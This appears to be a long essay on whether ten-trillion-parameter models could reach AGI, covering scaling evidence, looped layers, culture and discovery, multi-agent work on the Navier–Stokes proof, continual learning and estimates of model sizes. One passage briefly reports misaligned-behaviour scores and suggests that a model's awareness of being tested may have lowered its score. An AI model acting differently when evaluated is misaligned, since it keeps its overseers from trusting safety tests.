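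Mowshowitz (2026) infers in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, apart from GPT-4.5's larger size, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from reasoning and other training after pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* likewise finds that progress accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared.

### Larger models may gain more from the same training

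Someone who emphasizes model size can reply that these comparisons are unfair because the smaller models had reasoning training and GPT-4.5 didn't. OpenAI predicted that models like GPT-4.5 would be a stronger foundation for reasoning, but it never released a reasoning version of GPT-4.5.

A larger model would probably benefit more from reinforcement learning. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, they earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, compared with 57% for a model that solves it 10% of the time. A better pretrained model can therefore learn from harder problems.

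Several experiments support this. DeepSeek also tried large-scale reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, which reached 47% on AIME 2024, compared with 71% for the 671-billion-parameter model. Later in 2025, Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues used the same training recipe on two of Meta's models, a dense model with eight billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 109 billion, of which 17 billion are active. The larger model surpassed the smaller one's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

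The models in each of these pairs also differed in architecture and pretraining. Zelin Tan and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of size by training several sizes of one model family, Qwen2.5, on mathematics problems. For a given amount of compute, larger models trained for fewer steps did better than smaller ones trained for more. None of these models had anywhere near ten trillion parameters, so it isn't known whether the advantage continues at that size.

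DeepSeek's results also suggest that a model may need to be large to discover good ways of reasoning but not to use them. When DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on R1's solutions, instead of having it learn by trial and error, the model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, slightly higher than the large model scored after reinforcement learning alone.

Researchers still disagree about how much pretraining limits later learning. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning with the pretrained models they came from. The reasoning models did better with one attempt per problem, but with enough attempts, sometimes hundreds, the original models solved more problems. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach. Researchers at Nvidia then trained a small model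 for longer on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model never did. If Yue's group is mostly right, pretraining sets the limit on what a model can learn later, and size matters more than GPT-4.5's scores suggest.

Anthropic has released some evidence about behaviour rather than ability. 机器之心 reports that four Claude models went through the same round of later training in 2026, starting from base models of increasing size and strength. Their average score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may have lowered its score.

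*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes OpenAI's data as evidence that pretraining has not reached its limits. Pachocki goes further, arguing that other training methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict data.

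These figures are stronger evidence for the value of pretraining than for the value of size, because better data and algorithms also lower loss. OpenAI's sample of code was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Improvement in capability scores also hasn't sped up nearly as much as improvement in loss.

### How quickly the necessary size falls

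Anson Ho and colleagues measured the contribution of better methods in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They first had to compare models from different years that had taken different tests, so they gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and fitted both to the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here α is how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With all models on one scale, the researchers could compare how much training compute different generations needed to reach the same capability. They estimated that this amount falls about sixfold a year, compared with the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that undermined Cotra's forecast.

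Other estimates differ widely. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a 60-fold annual gain for developers matching a level that someone else has already reached. A reader objected that the figure depends on models such as Grok 3, whose developers probably used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models can easily match these with far less compute.

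Some improvements in method also help more at larger scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design saves only about 10% of the compute in a small training run but makes a large one four times as efficient. If many improvements are like this, developers could benefit from them only because they were also scaling up.

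The number of parameters needed for a given score has fallen even faster than sixfold a year. According to Stanford's AI Index for 2025, the smallest model to score above 60% on the MMLU exam questions in 2022 was PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. By 2024 Microsoft's Phi-3-mini did so with 3.8 billion, a 142-fold reduction in two years. Chaojun Xiao and colleagues found in 2025 that, among open models, the parameters needed for equal performance halved about every three and a half months, which is roughly an elevenfold reduction a year. Part of the reduction comes from training small models on far more text than Chinchilla's rule recommends, which saves parameters but not compute. Small models can also learn from the output of larger ones, and developers may choose training text that resembles the tests.

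Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations in training. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Kaplan's claim covers only "most" of the models, so the largest may have used more. He also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any single run. Compute would still be important, because running experiments and producing training data also require it.

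A dense ten-trillion-parameter model trained by Chinchilla's rule would take over 100 times as much compute, so most of the Claude models of 2026 can't be that kind of model. They could still have many parameters in total, since the ten-trillion-parameter mixture of experts in the earlier example would need slightly less than 10^26 operations.

### GLM-5.4 and reused layers

M6-10T gained parameters without doing any more calculation per token. GLM-5.4, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced in November 2026, does more calculation per token without adding parameters. It has about 750 billion parameters in 78 layers. Maier (2026) explains in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* that tokens pass once through the first 26 layers, twice through the next 28 and once through the last 24. Each token therefore goes through 106 steps of processing, over a third more than the number of stored layers.

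Z.ai reasons that tasks such as large software projects need more calculation per token rather than more stored knowledge. Looped models have tended to do worse than ordinary ones when developers train them from scratch on the same budget, so Z.ai converted a model it had already trained. At first the numbers passing through the network grew with each loop, until the later layers received inputs unlike those in their training. Z.ai fixed this by adding gates that control how much each pass changes those numbers.

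The company claims that GLM-5.4 matches models with two to three trillion parameters, but it released no benchmark scores for the full model. Its best evidence is a comparison of two 30-billion-parameter models, one with the loop and one without. The looped model had about 10% more training compute and scored higher on AIME 2025 (30% vs. 19%) and GPQA (56% vs. 48%). The gain was smaller on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions (75% vs. 72%). The loop clearly helped, particularly with mathematics, but neither this comparison nor the extra third of processing shows that the full model performs like one three or four times its size.

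Other developers are trying the same approach, including Thinking Machines Lab, whose Inkling 2 Mini model runs its middle layers three times for every token (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.4*). The company says this helps the model reach the right answer with fewer written tokens, so repeating layers may replace some written reasoning as well as some parameters.

### A moving threshold

Suppose that with the methods of December 2026, building AGI required a dense model with ten trillion parameters. If the compute needed kept falling sixfold a year, and developers split the reduction equally between model size and training text, the required size would fall by a factor of about 2.4 each year, to 4.1 trillion parameters by the end of 2027 and 1.7 trillion a year later. At the elevenfold rate for open models, it would fall below one trillion within a year.

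The claim that ten trillion parameters are enough therefore becomes more plausible every year, but the number also becomes less informative. The number of parameters needed probably won't fall equally quickly for every ability. Better training can make a small model reason much more effectively, but each parameter can hold only a few bits, so an AGI that had to know as much as GPT-4.5 without looking anything up would need to be larger than one with a search tool.

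Developers are still making models larger even as methods improve, since a larger model can use the same improvements. On the day GLM-5.4 came out, 吕 (2026) reported in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* that Z.ai's management expected to release its successor in December with about three trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4.

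## Ten thousand agents on one problem: can models inherit and extend culture?

More parameters, better training and longer thinking all improve a single problem-solver, but people seldom solve hard problems alone or from scratch. In November 2017 François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, used this fact to argue against an "intelligence explosion". In that scenario, an AI slightly better than people at designing AI repeatedly improves itself and soon far surpasses them.

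### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, Chollet argues that most human intelligence lies in civilization rather than in the brain. Someone with great potential born 10,000 years ago would probably have learned one language with fewer than 5,000 words, and would never have learned to read. Children who grow up without human company never develop normal human abilities. If brains were the main limit, people with very high IQs would have correspondingly great power over the world, but they don't. He concludes that an AI with a superhuman brain would achieve about as much as a clever person does today, and that better AI would come gradually from the work of civilization as a whole.

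Nine days later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, published *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky replies that the visual part of the brain doesn't develop properly without light either. Children have always had both light and company, so evolution had no reason to produce a brain that could do without them. We can't infer from this how much information a child takes from other people, or whether an engineer could build a mind that needs less. People with high IQs all have much the same kind of brain, and even Einstein's was not 100 times larger than anyone else's. Their achievements therefore don't show the limits of a very different mind, just as the cleverest chimpanzee's achievements don't show that people can't walk on the Moon.

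Yudkowsky's main example is Go. People built up their knowledge of the game over many generations, and nobody could rediscover that knowledge alone and then beat the best players. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and played against itself for three days. It then won all 100 games against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

But AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in those three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. It did without human culture by building up its own long history of games. This was possible because a computer can play Go very fast and the rules determine who has won. Nobody has a comparable simulator for running a company or treating a disease.

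Yudkowsky also doubts that many minds together achieve much more than one. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, won a single game over the internet against thousands of people advised by four chess masters. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that human brains combine inefficiently, because speech carries so little information between them. But Kasparov's opponents chose each move by vote, which is a poor way to divide up a problem. Kasparov had also spent years studying other people's games, so he didn't win by brainpower alone.

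Chollet gives good reasons to think people need culture, but it doesn't follow that a machine would need as long to acquire it. Every newborn has to start learning from the beginning, as Yudkowsky notes, while a computer can copy what another computer has learned.

### Two lessons for language models

Both men were writing before language models could do much, and people have since drawn opposite lessons from the importance of culture. Some who expect scaling to succeed describe the start of human culture as a one-time transition. Before language, an animal learned mostly from its own life, but language let each person learn from a compressed record of what earlier people had found out. On this view, the human brain is an ordinary primate brain made larger, and the jump in ability came from the new training data. Because a language model trains on that record from the start, they expect that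 AI won't repeat the jump and that its main advantages over people will be speed and ease of copying.

Pretraining would answer the objection that a ten-trillion-parameter model lacks the culture behind human intelligence, because it supplies that culture and more parameters can hold more of it. But people don't write down everything they pass on. A recipe for nardoo flour could easily omit the step that prevents illness if its writers didn't know why the step mattered. A model that has absorbed existing culture may also be unable to add to it.

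Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that models transmit and reorganise culture rather than think for themselves, and compare the models with print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a language model similarly produces a useful but incomplete summary of a huge body of text. Culture has to take some outward form, such as speech or a diagram, to pass from one mind to another. Shalizi (2025), one of the four co-authors, says that language models change this step, as printing did, and calls them a new form of information retrieval. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) calls it a category error to see models as self-motivated agents in the making.

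Farrell and colleagues think innovation requires other abilities: acting on a changing world, revising beliefs as evidence comes in, and setting new goals. If nobody did these things, there would be nothing worth imitating. They expect that scaling up current designs won't produce these abilities, though they accept that some future artificial system could have them.

Their description fits a reasoning model with tools less well than it fits a model that only predicts text. An agent that runs a program, sees it fail and tries something else is revising its approach in response to evidence, at least in a narrow sense. People also build most new ideas out of old ones. Testing whether models can produce knowledge that their training text didn't contain would better separate the two views.

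### Models trained only on old text

One test is to train a model on text up to a past date and see whether it can make later discoveries. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model with no knowledge from after 1911 could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to forget what came later doesn't reliably remove the knowledge, so researchers can't rely on instructions alone.

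*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest models of this kind, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The team compared talkie with a model that had the same design and training compute but was trained on modern web text. Talkie scored lower on knowledge questions, but removing questions that made no sense in 1930 closed about half the gap. The two models performed similarly on language understanding and numerical tasks.

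The team also tested whether such models could write programs in Python, a language that first appeared in 1991. They showed each model a few example programs and allowed 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved some problems, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. One prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. That suggests some grasp of inverse operations, slightly more than repeating what it had read. Results improved slowly with larger training runs but remained far below those of models trained on the web.

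Poor scans make old text hard to learn from. Models trained on pages transcribed by conventional software learned only 30% as efficiently as those trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Later knowledge also leaks into the training text, and Talkie learned about the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany this way. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses 2,344 historical events to check such models for leaks, and warns that even a correct answer about an early event could come from a modern account of it.

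The supply of old text also limits how large these models can usefully be. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a trillion tokens is enough for a dense model with 50 billion parameters. A ten-trillion-parameter model would need 200 times as much text, so a developer limited to English text written by 1930 would gain little from a model that large.

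Even a better model might not give a clear answer. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) reports that a project called Machina Mirabilis has attempted Hassabis's test, and also suggests testing AI in artificial worlds with hidden laws. If AI could find those laws, or rediscover relativity, and still produced no comparable new physics, the remaining theories might be too complex or too hard to test. Somebody also has to choose which observations the model receives, and a list that puts Mercury's odd orbit next to the fact that all objects fall at the same rate already contains part of Einstein's insight.

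### Discoveries made after a model's training

Modern models contain far more knowledge, and researchers can test them on findings published after their training data ends. *InquiTree* (2026) does this with research tasks based on 30 papers. Every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after its cutoff than on earlier ones, which suggests that some of their apparent research ability is recall. But the sample is small, the later papers may have been harder, and some cutoff dates are estimates.

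In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave models the papers that a later paper had built on and asked them to predict the later paper's central idea. They collected 17,000 such examples from eight fields and used reinforcement learning to train a model with only four billion parameters. A separate model that predicts how often papers will be cited scored the trained model's ideas above the original model's 68% of the time. So training improved a small model's ability to combine existing ideas. But the test supplied the papers, and choosing which papers to combine is a large part of research.

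Agents can also find patterns without explaining them. In *EurekaBench* (2026), agents run long series of experiments to work out the mechanism behind an observation, such as how an ice shelf flows. They beat human scientists at predicting results but fell well short of them in scientific insight. Ptolemy's astronomy similarly predicted the positions of planets quite well without correctly explaining their motion. The *EurekaBench* result is probably the best recent support for Farrell and colleagues' view.

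*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) offers a possible explanation of how models get beyond their training text, based on monofacts, which are facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Statisticians have long used observations that occur only once to estimate how much a sample has missed. If 200 of 1,000 observations are of things seen only once, there is about a 20% chance that the next observation will be of something new. Earlier research had linked monofacts to hallucinations, the false but plausible statements that models produce. In the paper's experiments, changing the share of monofacts in the training data also changed how often models found correct results in materials science and genomics that they couldn't have seen. Discoveries and errors may therefore partly come from the same tendency to go beyond known facts, and a model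 that produces both needs a way to tell them apart.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a human researcher who independently pursued and published an idea that The AI Scientist, an automated research system, had already proposed. This suggests the idea had value, but it is only an anecdote, and a system that proposes many ideas will sometimes hit on a good one.

### Generations of learning agents

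For knowledge to accumulate, a group also has to keep its good ideas and build on them. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether small neural networks could do this. In one task, an agent moved around a grid of 49 squares, seeing only the nine in front of it, and had to work out what order to visit the goals in. In another, it had to find a short route between cities without knowing where all of them were.

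Each new agent could at first watch the best agent of the previous generation, but had to rely increasingly on itself with each attempt. Over five attempts, for example, the chance of seeing the older agent at any moment would fall from 100% to 75%, 50%, 25% and finally zero. In one version of the experiment, agents first practised with a demonstrator that made mistakes, so that they learned not to copy blindly.

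The researchers then compared a chain of generations with a single agent that had as much experience as all the generations combined. The chain did better on every task, both when the parameters stayed fixed and only the agents' short-term memory changed, and when each generation began with random parameters. Starting from scratch, which Yudkowsky counts as a human handicap, seems to have helped here, perhaps because a new agent isn't stuck with its predecessor's bad habits. Still, the tasks were simple and had clear scores, and the researchers themselves picked the best agent for the next generation to watch.

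Language models can build on one another's strategies too, though some do it better than others. In 2024 Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had groups of models play a game in which everyone gains if players are generous, but each player has an incentive to keep everything. The most successful half of each generation survived, and new players saw the survivors' strategies before choosing their own. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative over the generations and ended up much richer than groups of GPT-4o.

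Repeated copying tends to lose information unless there is some form of selection. When Jérémy Perez and colleagues had models pass a text along a chain, its length and tone often drifted towards what the model tends to produce. The drift was stronger when the instructions were more open-ended. Similarly, models that train repeatedly on one another's output lose rare facts.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, prevents such losses by checking every change. It keeps a collection of computer programs, has language models modify the better ones, and runs the new versions to score them. Useful changes stay in the collection so later attempts can build on them. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous general method, which dated from 1969, needed 49. The models' parameters didn't change during the search, so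 the improvements accumulated in the collection of programs.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026 OpenAI applied many agents and automatic checking to a far harder problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. The problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow that follows these equations can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for the answer since 2000.

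OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force sets it in motion. It forms a vortex that shrinks and stretches as it speeds up, while the fluid's total energy stays finite. The proof is also written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

The official problem has four versions, and proving any one of them settles it. In two of them the flow always stays smooth, and in the other two it can break down. OpenAI assigned the two possibilities to separate groups of agents. Agents could exchange messages within their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They also tried some related problems. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and solved one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction).

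OpenAI then moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later it used its coding tool Codex to collect each group's most useful findings and wrote them into new prompts. A group of about 10,000 agents given such prompts found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version.

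OpenAI hasn't published how the agents in that group divided the work, but an experiment by Cursor, a programming software company, shows one way to do it. Cursor organised hundreds of agents into planners, workers and judges to write a web browser (Fortune, 2026). It had first given all agents equal roles, but 20 of them got about as much done as two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for one another.

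The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, nearly ten times as much text as a person could read in a lifetime. If all ten thousand agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. The total was probably lower, since OpenAI moved many of them to the problem partway through. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all its attempted problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million.

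How much the large number of agents helped depends on how different their attempts were. Suppose each agent has one chance in 10,000 of finding a crucial idea. If they search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% with 100 agents and 63% with 10,000. If every agent tries the same thing, the extra copies are useless. All the agents ran on versions of one model, so OpenAI had good reason to push its groups towards different approaches. Adding agents also can't help much with a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before.

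The agents built on a great deal of human work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a method that combines infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow into one flow that breaks down. Their method needed a force that wasn't smooth enough to meet the official conditions, and the AI-assisted proofs overcame that obstacle. Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, alleges that OpenAI took up their method after hearing of their progress. OpenAI denies the allegation.

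Even so, nobody had proved the result before, so the agents added to human knowledge as well as passing it on. That discovery is hard to reconcile with the strict view that language models only transmit culture. Farrell and colleagues could answer that people chose the problem, moved the agents around and decided when to merge their findings. The same researchers had also suggested that "society-like" groups of different models might debate and combine their perspectives. But if such groups can make discoveries, we can infer less about what AI can do from the limits of a single model.

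The result partly supports Chollet too, because the agents depended on centuries of accumulated mathematics. But it counts against his expectation that better AI would contribute only at civilization's usual pace, at least in a field where a computer can check the answer. In medicine or economics, agents would often have to wait for an experiment or for events to unfold before they could check theirs.

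The case can't show how much the model's size mattered. OpenAI says its internal model was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, but it hasn't published the parameter count, and it switched to a further-trained version during the search. Separating the model's contribution from the group's would require giving the same problem to 10,000 copies of a weaker model, and to a few copies of the stronger one for much longer. Nobody has published such a comparison. A group can still get much more done than one copy of the same model, so a test of a ten-trillion-parameter model's abilities should specify how many copies may work together.

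### Keeping what a model learns

A mathematician who had spent a century on Navier–Stokes would have learned more than the final proof, such as which approaches fail and how to spot a promising one. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed in use, so what an agent learns stays in its prompt or notes and disappears if nobody saves it. An agent that spends a week learning the quirks of a company's software may have to start again the next week. A model capable of continual learning would keep learning from its own experience after training ends.

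Saving the full record isn't enough, because a model can read only a limited amount at once. A model whose prompt can hold a million tokens could read less than a hundred-thousandth of what the Navier–Stokes agents wrote. A person or program has to decide what is worth keeping, as Codex did when it collected findings from the groups.

Developers could address this by continuing to train the model as it works, but learning something new can damage what the model already knows, because all its knowledge shares the same parameters. This problem is called catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to other numbers, then trained it to add two. It quickly lost the first skill. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples with the new ones, but this takes more computation. With constant updates, a model might also memorise one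 customer's private data and reveal it to another, or pick up bad behaviour after the developer has finished testing it for safety.

Most systems in 2026 therefore keep the parameters fixed and store experience elsewhere. Agents write notes, search earlier conversations and load written instructions for particular jobs. Voyager, an early example from 2023, used GPT-4 to play Minecraft. It saved each program it wrote that worked, such as one for making a tool, and could reuse it in more complicated ones. Its progress levelled off sooner without these saved programs. But saved notes and programs take time to find and read, and they can't easily record a skill that is hard to put into words.

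Some AI developers do update their models' parameters from experience. In 2025 Cursor began retraining its code-suggestion model several times a day, based on which suggestions programmers accepted. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. This works partly because the task is narrow and users give feedback within seconds.

Learning new facts one after another is harder. Also in 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues taught a model to write its own training notes after reading a passage, and then trained it on those notes. Its score on questions about the passage, answered without the text, rose from 33% to 47%. But as the researchers added more passages in sequence, it did worse on the earlier ones.

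A company can train each new model on records of how people used the previous one, so experience accumulates across generations. But this takes months, and the company decides what to pass on. If developers could prevent forgetting, thousands of copies might each learn a different job and then combine what they learned in one set of parameters. A ten-trillion-parameter model would have more room for that knowledge than a smaller one.

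## The models of about ten trillion parameters in 2026

No developer has confirmed releasing a well-trained language model with ten trillion parameters. Several companies were reportedly working at or near that size in 2026. Some of the year's best models may already have reached it, but the leading American companies keep their parameter counts secret. The available figures range from published counts to claims in anonymous posts.

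| Model | Total parameters | Basis for the number | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | published by the developer | released in April 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | published by the developer | released in July 2026 |
| Grok 4.8 | 2.5 trillion | Elon Musk's statement | in beta testing in December 2026 |
| Grok 5 | 6 or 10 trillion | Musk's statements | unreleased in December 2026 |
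| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 5 to 10 trillion | outside estimates | released in June 2026 |
| ByteDance's next model | up to 10 trillion | unnamed sources in the press | in pretraining in August 2026 |
| OpenAI's "Bel" | more than 10 trillion | rumour | unconfirmed |

The most reliable parameter counts come from open models, because anyone can download them and count the parameters. Chinese developers have been enlarging these models quickly. According to *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026), Alibaba passed a trillion parameters in September 2025 and DeepSeek followed in April 2026. Kimi K3, released three months later, is one of the largest open models so far, with just over a quarter of ten trillion parameters.

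In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was training a model with as many as ten trillion parameters. Free Press Journal's *ByteDance Is Reportedly Training A 10 Trillion-Parameter AI Model* adds that the newspaper couldn't verify the details and that the final size could still change. The model was in pretraining, which typically takes three to six months, so it might not finish until early 2027. Several other Chinese labs were working on models of about five trillion parameters.

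The evidence about OpenAI is weaker. 凤凰网's *ChatGPT新模型Bel被曝预训练完成，参数高达10万亿* (2026) collects leaks that OpenAI first pretrained a model code-named Doug, the base for GPT-6 Astra, and then the larger Bel. Bel could supposedly work for days without help and store lessons from its work in a set of fast-changing parameters. If true, this would be a form of continual learning and would matter more than the parameter count. But the article says the rumours may be exaggerated. They also fit poorly with the earlier rumour that GPT-6 had ten trillion parameters, since the leakers present Bel as the first model to reach that size.

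### Estimating the size of Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos is the released model that outsiders most often say has about ten trillion parameters. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of security organisations in April 2026. In June it launched Mythos 5, also for a restricted group, and Fable 5 for the public. Anthropic has not disclosed the size of any of these models.

The ten-trillion figure circulated before any of these models came out. AInauten's *Anthropic Claude Mythos AI World's Newest Obsession a 10-Trillion Parameter* (2026) attributes it to a March report by the website Geeky Gadgets and notes that no announcement or technical paper supported it. In August the *Financial Times* gave industry estimates of about eight trillion parameters for Mythos 5 and five trillion for Fable 5. The two estimates can't both be right, because Anthropic describes the two as the same underlying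 model with different safeguards. The people who made them probably had little inside information.

Some outsiders estimate the models' size from hardware. A model runs most efficiently when all its parameters fit in the memory of one tightly connected group of chips. A rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips has about 21 terabytes of fast memory. At one byte per parameter, a ten-trillion-parameter model would fill about half of that and leave the rest for users' prompts. This makes ten trillion a convenient size for 2026 hardware, but other sizes would fit too.

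Prices are a poor guide to the models' size. Mythos 5 cost less than half as much to use as Mythos Preview, and in November Anthropic cut the price of output from $50 to $40 per million tokens when it replaced version 5.1 with 5.2 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). The models may have become smaller, or Anthropic may have found cheaper ways to run them or accepted a lower profit.

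Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to infer size from what a model knows. The idea is that better training can teach a small model to reason, but an arbitrary fact, such as the year a minor museum opened, takes up space in the parameters. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity and gave them to open models of known size. Scores rose by about 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. In the first version of the paper, the fitted line gave

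size in billions of parameters = 10^((score − 0.132) / 0.147)

GPT-5.5, OpenAI's spring 2026 model, scored 71.9%. Subtracting 0.132 from 0.719 and dividing by 0.147 gives 3.99, and 10^3.99 is about 9,800 billion, or nearly ten trillion parameters. Li reported 9.7 trillion. One extra percentage point in the score raises the estimate by 17%. Thompson, who publishes his own estimates of model sizes, quotes the estimate's margin of error as 3.2 to 28.7 trillion.

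*Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* found that even this margin was too narrow. Li had subtracted points for wrong answers but had not let a model's score at any level of difficulty fall below zero. This inflated the scores of small models, which often guess wrongly, and made the line too flat, so a slightly better score implied a much larger model. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had incorrect reference answers. After correcting both problems, the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had about 1.5 trillion parameters, though this estimate was also uncertain.

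In a reply, Li listed estimates under various scoring rules, ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and from 6.4 to 40.8 trillion for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models, and a revised version of the paper gives broad ranges instead of single figures.

Refusals can also distort these size estimates. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5% on the revised test, and Opus 4.8 scored only 61.9%. Taken literally, that drop would mean the newer model had about a sixth as many parameters. Li thinks it more likely that Opus 4.8 declines to answer more often when it is unsure. Anthropic's most capable models could therefore be considerably larger than this kind of test suggests.

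### Musk and Grok 5

Elon Musk has come closest to publicly promising AGI from a model of this size, in his statements about Grok 5. In August 2025 he said of the model, which is being developed by his company xAI (now part of SpaceX), "I think it has a shot at being true AGI" (Buntz, 2025, *Grok-5*). On 17 September he posted, "I now think @xAI has a chance of reaching AGI with @Grok 5" (TechRadar, *Elon Musk thinks Grok 5 might actually reach AGI*). In October he put the chance at 10% (Molla, *Musk says Tesla will be one of first companies to reach AGI*).

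A month later, at an investment conference on 14 November, Musk said that Grok 5 would have six trillion parameters, twice as many as the models underlying Grok 3 and Grok 4. According to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), he also said that it would understand live video and make its own tools, and he again estimated a 10% chance of AGI. He planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026.

Buntz was sceptical at the time and compared Grok 5 to the *Yamato*, the enormous Japanese battleship that aircraft carriers had made obsolete. Buntz expected Grok 5 to be competitive but to hit "the same reasoning ceiling as everyone else". Other companies' models have since passed any ceiling that was visible in December 2025. It is still unclear whether a very large model was the best way to get past it.

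On 8 April 2026, Musk posted a list of seven models in training at Colossus 2, the company's data centre in Memphis. Basenor's *SpaceXAI Colossus 2 Is Training 7 AI Models at Once* dates the post, and Band Protocol's *Elon Musk SpaceXAI Colossus 2* reproduces it. One model was an image generator. The others had one trillion parameters (two versions), 1.5 trillion (two versions), six trillion and ten trillion. Musk added, "Some catching up to do." He did not say which model would become Grok 5. One user on X estimated that the largest would cost at least $1.5 billion and predicted that xAI would match Anthropic's Mythos in about four months.

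That prediction was wrong. xAI's next models were much smaller. Grok 4.5 used a base model with 1.5 trillion parameters, according to *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* (Free Press Journal). *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away* (Mullick, 2026) reports that Musk announced a 2.1-trillion-parameter Grok 4.7 in July. Grok 4.8 was to have 2.5 trillion. When someone asked in November how it compared with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Musk replied "Not as good" and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece (Schock, 2026, *Grok 4.8*). He expected Grok 5 to surpass Opus 5.5, perhaps in two or three months.

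In early December 2026, Grok 5 was still unreleased and Grok 4.8 was in beta testing. xAI had not announced Grok 5's final parameter count, active parameters or training compute. Musk's earlier forecasts of AGI had also been too early. In April 2024 he expected it within two years, and in December 2025 he said that xAI could reach it as early as 2026. ITPUB's *Musk Claims Grok 5 Is AGI* reports that he said "Grok 5 is AGI" in April 2026. That claim is hard to take seriously because the model was still in training.

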